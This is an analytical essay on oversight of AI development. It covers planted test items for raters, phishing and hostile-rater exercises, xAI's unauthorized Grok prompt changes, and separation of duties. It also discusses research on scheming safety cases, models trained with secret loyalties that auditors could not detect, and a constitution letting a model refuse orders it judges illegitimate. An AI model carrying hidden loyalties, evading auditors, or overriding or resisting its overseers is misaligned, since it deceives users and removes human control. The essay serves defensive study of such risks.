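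Charlie, the reader who wanted an AI to predict a committee's decision instead of convening the committee, also argued that a real committee is easier to manipulate than the AI's prediction. Bridgers and colleagues replied that AI systems could learn to collude, deceive and sabotage, and might behave differently once in use. People can do all of this too, but Jain and colleagues point out that we have much more experience protecting critical systems from people. An AI judge that replaced a thousand raters would also have as much influence as a guideline author, since a single change to it could affect every label.

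## Testing whether overseers catch what they should

Extra raters and AI judges reveal an error only when someone disagrees about it. To find out how many errors everyone misses, a developer has to red-team the overseers by inserting errors on purpose and counting how many they catch.

Without such tests, claims about human oversight are hard to check. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that normal oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and objected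 that DeepMind had asserted this premise without demonstrating it. DeepMind labeled its support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither and called the premise "an intuitive analogy". They also said DeepMind did not specify what the oversight consisted of in practice.

### Four kinds of test

A planted item is a test case with a known answer, mixed unannounced into an overseer's normal work. For example, the developer might add a chatbot response that cites a nonexistent court case and see whether the overseer approves it.

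A repeated item is one that the same rater has judged before. It needs no answer key, so it also works for value judgments. But a rater who remembers their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, and honest people often change their minds, as they did in the three-day experiment described earlier. A sudden drop in a rater's consistency is more informative than consistency that has always been low, because the drop may mean that someone else has started using the account.

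Testers can simulate bribes and pressure to see whether an overseer can be corrupted. A stranger might offer a rater money to favor a certain brand, or someone posing as a manager might ask a reviewer to withdraw a sound objection. The best outcome is that the overseer reports the approach, because a real attacker who is refused but not reported can try the next person.

In a hostile-rater exercise, a trusted colleague uses an ordinary rater's account and tries to corrupt the labels. The exercise tests the checks on raters more than it tests any particular rater.

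Ditz and colleagues recommend training for overseers that includes simulated phishing and role play. But their red teaming targets an organization's IT systems, which a bribe may not involve.

### Running a planted-item program

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend planting items that have a certain answer and look like the rest of the work. They tested the second criterion on 90 people recruited online. Some received ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear answer, and others received comparisons with an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which mainly tests whether someone is reading at all. The ordinary-looking comparisons better separated people who were accurate on the rest of the task from people who were not.

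A full program might go as follows:

1. List the failures that matter most, such as approving invented sources or dangerous advice, and collect several cases of each.
2. Have at least two people work out each answer separately, and keep only the cases on which they agree and can cite a fact or written rule.
3. Match the planted items to normal ones in length, format and source. Then ask a few raters to guess which are planted, and rewrite any that they can spot.
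4. Include good answers that look suspicious. Otherwise a rater could score perfectly by rejecting everything.
5. Give different raters different items at unpredictable times, and retire items after a few uses so that raters can't warn one another.
6. Decide what score will trigger action before seeing any results.
7. Look at the items before the people. If many good raters miss the same item, the answer key or the guideline is probably wrong.
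8. When a rater scores badly, recheck a sample of their real labels, explain the guideline again and run a second test. Keep the planted items themselves out of the training data.

Liu and colleagues offer a shortcut for the second step, in which a reward model picks out the comparisons it is most confident about and people then check them. In most of their six datasets, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. However, the reward model was trained on earlier raters' labels, so it may be just as confident about an error those raters shared, and a test built this way would mark down anyone who noticed that error.

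They also show mathematically that paid raters respond to the test. If raters know the score that earns a bonus, they can save effort by aiming just above it, which leaves more of them near the line where luck decides. In an ordinary statistical test, this luck would shrink exponentially as the number of items n grows. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

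$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

Going from 25 items to 100 therefore reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

### What sixty clean results show

Suppose a rater judges 60 planted items and misses none. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)^60. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-m)^{60}=0.05,\qquad m\approx 0.049$$

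The developer can say with 95% confidence that the rater misses fewer than about 5% of items like these. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. A single miss would raise the limit to about 7.7%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 items without a miss.

The words "items like these" matter a great deal. Suppose a hostile rater cheats only on one subject, which appears in one item in a thousand, and the developer picks planted items at random. The chance that any of the 60 touches the subject is

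$$1-0.999^{60}\approx 0.058$$

A rater who falsifies every label on that subject therefore has a 94% chance of never being tested on it. The developer would need about 3,000 random items to have a 95% chance of including at least one on the subject.

Choosing subjects deliberately works much better. The developer could list 20 subjects that an attacker might care about and plant three items on each. If the rater's subject is on the list and the rater cheats on half of the items about it, the developer will catch at least one false label 87.5% of the time. But the developer has to guess the right subject, and the rater may get suspicious when a rare subject keeps coming up.

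Honest people also miss planted items. Imagine 1,000 raters who each judge 60 planted items. Of these raters, 980 are careful but miss 2% of the items, and 20 are careless and miss 15%. If the developer accused everyone who missed at least one item, it would accuse 70% of the careful raters. If it accused only those who missed at least five, it would accuse about 19 careless raters and seven careful ones, so about a quarter of the accused would still be careful.

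### Fake bombs and rare targets

Airports have long run planted-item programs. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and record whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

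Researchers asked how many tests it takes to measure screeners reliably enough to compare them fairly. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but decisions about an individual need at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

| Reliability | Fake images needed per screener |
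|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 to 728 |

The ranges cover eight half-year periods. The numbers rose over time because the average screener eventually detected more than 90% of the fake images, so scores could differ little between people. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

A standard formula estimates the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

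$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

On average, 125 images gave a reliability of 0.7. For 60 images, k is 0.48 and the reliability is about 0.53, so nearly half of the variation between screeners would be luck. The figure could differ for raters, who may vary more or less than screeners. Sixty planted items can expose a very careless rater, but they are a poor basis for ranking raters or setting their pay.

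The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored better on the fake images also did better on these tests, which suggests that the scores measure something useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. An earlier study found that about a third of such fake images looked unrealistic. A developer should similarly expect planted errors to be easier to catch than errors a model has learned to hide, so a rater's score on planted errors probably overstates how well they catch hidden ones.

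*EduPanel* (2026) shows that the size of an error affects whether overseers catch it. Researchers deliberately introduced errors into some of an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors that were four points off but only 29% of errors that were two points off. A developer who planted only large errors would overestimate how well human review of AI judges works.

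A second lesson from airports and hospitals is that people more often miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see why. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from clutter did not reliably change. There was no clear evidence that professional searchers were less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker than the average.

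If this carries over from images to text, a rater who sees one dangerous answer in a thousand may approve it even though they would easily recognize it in a training exercise. Planted items could help by making such answers more common. If 2% of a rater's items are planted dangerous answers, the rater sees about 21 dangerous answers per thousand instead of one. However, the catch rate the developer measures under these conditions applies only while the planting continues.

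Planting also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven ways to reduce these misses. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image. A developer who wants to catch more errors, rather than measure how many get through, might therefore do as well by paying for a second rater.

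Feedback after every item may make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that it was associated with a larger shift toward reporting nothing, probably because it keeps reminding people how rare targets are. It also tells raters which items were planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may relax once the machine shows that a bag contains no fake image, even though the bag could still contain a real bomb. A weekly summary of results seems safer, but there is little evidence on delayed feedback.

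### The phishing trial

Planted items mostly test attention. Simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails, comes closer to testing resistance to bribes and pressure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzed an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each month, employees received one of several fake emails. Four randomly chosen groups saw training material if they clicked the link, and a fifth saw only an error page.

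The training barely helped. Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. People who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The choice of email mattered far more. A fake message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about vacation policy got 30.8%. A labeling vendor could similarly make its raters look almost impossible to bribe or very easy to bribe by changing the story or the amount in a simulated bribe. The developer can compare results from different tests only if it keeps the approach the same or gives a randomly chosen group the old version each time.

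The trial also shows that passing one test proves little. In the first month, 9.7% of employees failed, but by the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once. With enough attempts, an attacker will probably find a message that works on many people who passed earlier tests. A developer should therefore assume that some raters will give in, and should limit what each rater can change. It also shouldn't treat one failure as a sign of bad character, since more than half of that hospital's staff failed at least once.

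### Playing the hostile rater

A hostile-rater exercise needs a goal, such as reversing the model's preference on one company's products. In the invented labeling pipeline, a random 5% recheck would probably miss a rater who falsified ten labels. If the recheck does catch a false label, the exercise shows how the reviewer responds. The reviewer may simply correct that label and move on without wondering about the 95% that nobody rechecked.

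The colleague should keep a list of every false label, and someone outside the labeling team should hold a copy so that the developer can remove those labels before training. The developer should also approve the exercise in writing beforehand. Otherwise a real saboteur who was caught could claim to have been running a test.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI systems. A company would instruct a model to sabotage experiments, insert hidden flaws or manipulate evaluation results in a controlled setting, and report the percentage of attempts its oversight detects. The paper rates the feasibility as low to moderate because the setting has to resemble real work. Human raters can be tested during their real work, but each exercise takes a colleague's time, so there will be few. Even if reviewers caught the problem in all ten of ten exercises, the true miss rate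 could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The exercises are therefore more useful for finding where the checks fail than for estimating how often they fail.

### What developers are known to do

Published accounts of rater screening come mainly from research datasets, and commercial projects may differ. OpenAI's 2022 papers relied heavily on how often labelers agreed with one another and with the company's researchers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people rated the offensiveness of tweets in batches of 40 questions. Each batch included one instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated questions and two tweets that the researchers had already labeled. The researchers discarded any batch that failed two or more of these five checks, which removed 12% of the data.

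Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries about the values in AI answers, then built a preference dataset with more elaborate checks on its annotators. New annotators first completed ten training tasks. Overall, 9.4% of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant. For example, a request for help with a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave, and a group of 500 annotators could not start real work until it had passed at least 85% of its tests. The average annotator would have seen only about one attention test in ten tasks, so the two-failure rule could apply only to people who got at least two.

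During the main phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their preference choices in writing. Auditors graded the explanations without checking the choices against an answer key. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, and its final dataset has about 3,600 annotators. These measures should work well against people who click at random, but a hostile rater would pass the attention tests easily and could write a plausible reason for a dishonest choice.

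We know more about how reviewers on OpenAI projects look for raters who secretly use AI. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers must not use AI-detection tools or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very quickly. One instruction reads "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Reviewers are also told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

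The ban on detectors is sensible if the tools often misclassify human work as a chatbot's, but reviewers' own suspicions may be no more accurate. The developer could test reviewers on a mixture of work it knows people wrote and work it knows a chatbot wrote. Relying on a pattern of clues should reduce errors unless the clues are all signs of the same thing, but a fast, experienced writer with a formal style could show all of them.

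### When there is no answer key

Planted items need a right answer, and preference data often lacks one, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes. The developer can still write an answer key for a value judgment, but the test then measures whether raters agree with the person who wrote the key.

Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer frank answers about serious illness and 30% prefer gentle ones. The rule author prefers frankness, includes five such comparisons among the 60 planted items, and marks the frank answer as correct in each. Raters who consistently prefer gentle answers miss all five, so the developer removes these raters under the five-miss rule. The share of labels favoring frank answers then rises from 70% to nearly 100%. Agreement between raters rises too, so the program appears to have improved quality.

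Using only test cases that everyone agrees on, as the researchers in *CrowdWorkSheets* tried to do, avoids most of this harm. But the test then leaves out contested questions, where a hostile rater can do the most damage with the least risk. Auditing raters' written reasons is fairer because an auditor can accept a good reason for a choice they dislike, but it can exclude some raters. Zhang and colleagues required explanations in English from every country so that the vendor could audit them, and they acknowledge that this may have left out people who speak no English.

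For value judgments, the developer should plant test items only to check whether raters read the answers and followed the written procedure. Repeated items can give some evidence of whether a rater wavers, and simulated bribes can show whether a rater would let someone else choose the label. None of these tests can show that the rater has the right values.

### Accusations, consent and appeal

Any large project is likely to ban some raters by mistake. Scale AI's exposed files listed nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had banned by mistake. A wrongly banned rater loses income, and the developer can no longer use that rater's judgment.

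Secret evidence makes such mistakes harder to correct. If reviewers never say why they suspect a rater, the rater can't explain that they write quickly or learned formal English at school. The developer can keep its methods secret and still allow a fair appeal. Someone who played no part in the original decision could see all the evidence, look at the rater's drafts, and ask them to do a similar task on a video call. Raters should also be able to challenge the answer key, because it will be wrong about some planted items.

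Raters can consent to being tested without knowing which items are planted. The airport screeners knew about the fake images. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that they would be sent simulated phishing emails but not when, and their employer assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. A labeling company that uses test results to dismiss people cannot give that assurance, so its contracts should disclose the tests and the possible consequences of failing one. It should also pay the normal rate for planted items, since they take as long as any others.

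Simulated bribes need more care. A large offer to someone on $15 an hour may mostly test how badly they need the money, and a convincing one could lead them to do something they would never otherwise have done. A developer should use the results to improve its reporting channels, not to fire people who accepted. It should rehearse threats only as open role play with people who have agreed to it, because a realistic threat is frightening even if fake.

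If a rater's appeal succeeds, the developer should restore their account, give them back pay, and return their labels to the training data. Leaving the labels out would train the model as if the accusation were true.

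## Engineers, rule authors and executives

A rater who loses an account can appeal to someone else at the company who has the power to overturn the decision. Engineers, rule authors and executives have fewer people above them, and one of their decisions can outweigh thousands of ratings. Editing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation with a chatbot, changes a finished model's answers at once, while a change to a rater guideline requires new labels and further training to take effect.

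### Two unapproved changes at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that the system was working as it should, since anyone could read the prompt.

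The open prompt helped, but only after one person had changed what Grok told the public. Babuschkin also said the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. A security engineer would ask why the software let one person make the change.

Early on May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and said its existing review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to a company statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

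xAI then announced three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

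### How the remedies held up

Less than two months later, on July 7, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok on X. The update restored instructions the company had retired, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

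Publishing the prompts gave no warning this time. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks such prompts on his blog, notes in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that the text xAI blamed was missing from the prompts the company had published. One missing line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended software that would update it whenever the live prompt changed.

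The July failure also came through code, so a review of the prompt file alone would have missed it. The review has to cover everything that can give the model instructions. The 16 hours suggest that the monitoring team was not yet working, did not recognize the problem, or lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

None of the three remedies restrained the person at the top. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, which is Musk's view (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). An official prompt change in July told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025).

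The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's system prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. They still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompts' influence had limits. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

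Requiring a second person's approval would probably not have prevented these changes, because xAI's owner wanted them. But reporters were able to use a record of old prompts to rerun earlier versions of Grok and show the public how it had changed. When changes are authorized, publishing them may be more useful than reviewing them.

### Splitting the power to change a model

Separation of duties would have addressed the February failure directly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that several people approve any change to training data or to the filters that clean it. It also recommends that several people approve a model's release, and that someone independent check that the released model is the approved one. The table extends the same idea to reward code, behavior documents and prompts.

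| What someone could change | Who else should approve | What an auditor should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone who did not collect or clean it | The data that went into training and the approved data |
| Reward code, which turns ratings and test results into a training reward | An engineer on another team | The code that ran and the approved code |
| Behavior documents and rater guidelines | A second rule author and someone outside the team | The rules in use and the published rules |
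| System prompts and the code that assembles them | An engineer and a rule author | The text the model receives and the published text |
| The released model | Someone with no stake in the launch date | The model that is running and the approved model |

Finished files are easy to compare because any change to a file changes its digital fingerprint. An auditor who had compared fingerprints of Grok's live and published instructions in July would have found the mismatch without reading either. A model in training is harder to check because its internal numbers change constantly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a record at every step, but they expect this to take too much storage, and they call for more research.

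The approvals need a log that staff cannot rewrite, even on an executive's orders. The linked records described earlier for raters' labels would also work here.

It also matters who chooses the approver. Suppose 20 engineers can approve changes and two of them are colluding. If one of the two writes a change and chooses its approver, the accomplice will approve it every time. If software chooses at random from the other 19 engineers, it will choose the accomplice about 5% of the time. If it chooses two approvers, at least one will be honest.

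An honest approver can still miss a harmful change. Nobody can read a million training examples, and an instruction such as "be less preachy" looks harmless. Approvers should therefore see how the model answers a fixed set of questions before and after the change. Even then, a second person's approval of a value judgment doesn't establish that the judgment is right.

All this slows work down, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. They also point out that dividing knowledge about data filters between teams keeps most insiders from learning how to evade the filters, but concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. Emergencies are also difficult, because a company may have to remove a harmful instruction within minutes. A reasonable exception would let one person switch the system off or restore the last approved version, but not add anything new.

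### Lessons from vaults, guards and rigged drills

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which organizations misjudged their own people. Several involve safeguards that AI companies might rely on.

A two-person rule can fail if both people are coerced or collude. In 2004, thieves robbed a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault needed two managers to open it. They kidnapped the managers' families, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. In one database of insider crimes, about 10% involved more than one insider. An AI company could make coercion harder by choosing approvers in different offices and by delaying major changes for a day so that a threatened employee has time to raise the alarm.

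Testing can fail too. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. Guards also reportedly disabled the sensors that recorded when they were shot. The contractor earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI company that chooses its auditor, the date and the systems to be examined could get equally good results. Bunn and Sagan also recommend especially close monitoring of people who know how the monitoring works. The FBI analyst Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether he was under investigation.

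Organizations that regard their staff as an elite tend to assume that their own people won't betray them. In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, saying it would undermine her claim to be secular, and two of the guards later killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for purely personal or political reasons. Yet the officials' proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect, much as Scale AI's country bans treated honest raters. A rule that applies to everyone, including the chief executive, avoids singling people out.

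Loyalty checks also miss people who mean well, like the xAI employee in February. Bunn and Sagan describe a worker who allegedly planted a virus in a nuclear plant's control system to show that it needed better security. Grievances are easier to see. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion, and 97% of the insiders had already worried colleagues or supervisors. These figures support having a working complaints process, which Bunn and Sagan say is not very difficult or expensive to provide. They are less useful for predicting who will become a saboteur, because many people suffer setbacks or worry their colleagues without sabotaging anything.

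### Theft and secret changes

A company can lose control of a model if someone steals it, which breaches its confidentiality, or secretly changes it, which breaches its integrity. Many defenses against theft are designed to detect large files leaving the company, so they would miss an engineer who altered a training dataset. Unlike theft, which gives the thief a copy, a secret change affects everyone who uses the original model.

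Companies' published commitments have concentrated on theft. When Anthropic tightened its security for a new model in May 2025, it required two people to authorize access to the model's weights, the numbers someone needs to run a copy. But its policy at the time did not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", including staff with standing access to the systems that processed the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied its security levels to the research organization RAND's scale for protecting weights from theft. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework included outside security audits and limits on staff access. Some of these controls also make it harder to change a model secretly, but requiring two people to approve copying a model doesn't ensure that a second person must approve changes to its behavior.

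Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received too little attention, and that no framework for it matches RAND's work on theft. They also suspect that companies vet the data used in later training, including preference labels, less carefully than text from the public internet. Companies know that strangers try to poison internet text, but they may underestimate the risk from their own staff and suppliers.

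Outside assessments of the companies' frameworks are lukewarm. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but finds that frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Cs, and xAI a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so its grades reflect its own priorities. Unclear decision authority is still a basic flaw in this setting, because a reviewer cannot identify an unauthorized change without knowing who may authorize changes.

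Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, ranks three levels of protection in its research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Plan C consists only of testing the trained model for hidden aims. Plan B also prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt for another. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data. In January 2026, the note's author suspected that leading companies were still at Plan C. If so, an insider could avoid the test by replacing the tested model with an untested one.

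### Models with secret loyalties

The most serious use of such a gap would be to give a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, an executive or a company. The definition excludes loyalties that a company states openly, for example in a behavior document, because the public, the market and regulators can respond to those.

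Some of this is already possible. The paper summary *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained open models to favor a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could question the models but not inspect their internals, could not tell them from ordinary models. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

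These loyalties were narrow. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme for someone across many situations, but expected that to change soon. In its research note, Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

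The closest public case again involves Grok. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said this was unintended. It explained that when asked for an opinion, the model identified xAI as its maker and looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI then instructed the model to rely on its own analysis. If that account is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody meant to create one. The case shows that a model can favor its maker's owner without being instructed to. Users could spot this because the searches were visible.

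Opinions differ on who is most likely to create a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne rate governments as most likely to attack a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats company leaders and governments as the main concerns. Leaders can reach the training systems and get around monitoring, and they will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. They can also pass off unusual access as a business need. But Musk's public complaints about Grok suggest that an owner who wants a model to share his views may see no need to hide that. Secrecy becomes attractive when staff or customers would object, or when the loyalty would be illegal.

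The same essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that a model develops by accident:

- A defender may be able to copy the attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves.
- An insider will probably use AI to do the work, and the company can monitor what people ask its AI systems to do.
- An attacker is unlikely to reach every company, so models from different companies can check one another.
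- Catching an attacker once makes it hard for that person to try again.
- The list of likely principals is short, with about 25 at the top and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training.

The short list is useful because it limits false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of names, a list of 25 will usually produce none, while a list of 2,000 will produce about 20. The advice about catching an attacker once is weakest for chief executives, because it only works if someone has the power to dismiss them. Monitoring is also weak if the people who read the logs report to the person they are watching. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends strict access rules "including for executives", and warns that an insider could corrupt the monitoring software as well. Monitoring tools from an independent supplier would reduce that risk.

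### Who has the last word on values

Each of these defenses gives someone the power to approve, audit or dismiss. Adding another person to oversee them leaves the question of who checks the new overseer. Evidence can settle a factual question, but when a company decides how its model should talk about religion or abortion, someone has to make the final choice, and no higher authority can certify that this person's values are right.

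The best available substitute is the requirement proposed earlier for raters' value judgments, which defined failure by how a label came about. The same test can apply to rules. An auditor can show who proposed a rule, who approved it, whether anyone paid or threatened them, and whether the model received the published version, but not whether the rule is morally correct. By this test, the retired instructions that returned to Grok in July were a security failure regardless of their content. A published prompt that Musk ordered was not, though people may have good reasons to object to it.

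Publishing the rules lets outsiders make such objections, but few companies publish everything. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their leading products. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products, without mentioning xAI. He had noted earlier that Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The usefulness of publication also depends on readers having some way to respond. Customers can switch to another chatbot, but people affected by a government's use of a model usually can't.

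Law can give outsiders more power. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, companies that sign the safety chapter must report the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt contains. The code doesn't tell companies which values to choose, and a government that did would become the overseer with nobody above it. Banerjee and Aarne see a similar difficulty even in the simpler task of testing models for political bias, because every test involves a contested judgment about what counts as neutral.

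Public input gives more people a say in choosing the rules and gives those rules a better claim to legitimacy, but someone still has to run the process honestly. In 2023, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. Somebody still had to choose the participants, merge similar proposals and turn them into instructions, and the company was free to ignore the outcome. People can also manipulate a public vote, as Community Notes shows, and a majority can outvote those a rule affects most.

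### Models that question their developer's orders

A more unusual answer is to make the model a check on the people who control it. Anthropic does this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. If Claude has strong evidence that it has been stolen, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorization, it should stop helping and become "safely passive and non-participatory". The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

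OpenAI relied more on a fixed ranking of rules in its Model Spec of December 2025. The highest rules come only from the document, and no message to the model can override them, even a system message from OpenAI. If two of these rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". The ranking protects against an employee who slips an order into a prompt, as happened at xAI, but not against someone with the authority to rewrite the Model Spec.

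The main objection is that letting a model judge whether its overseers are legitimate weakens human control. An attacker could persuade it that its real developers are impostors. A model with harmful goals of its own could use the same excuse to ignore a correction. Even a good model would make mistakes, because it can judge only from the messages and data it receives. Suppose, with invented figures, that one order in 10,000 is illegitimate, and that the model detects 99% of illegitimate orders but wrongly rejects one legitimate order in 1,000. It would reject about ten legitimate orders for each illegitimate one it stopped.

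Anthropic responds by distinguishing refusal from resistance. Under the constitution, Claude should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown, even if it believes they are corrupt. A mistaken refusal then causes delay, but people can still correct the model. Companies could also reduce such mistakes by having software check that two authorized people had signed an order, so that the model would not have to guess whether it was authorized.

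This reply answers much of the objection, but it also limits the protection. If a model never resists retraining, an executive who controls the training can remove its willingness to refuse. The refusal may still delay the executive and alert other people, especially if retraining needs approvals and leaves a record that outsiders can see. A company that gives its model this role therefore still needs independent people to oversee the model's training.
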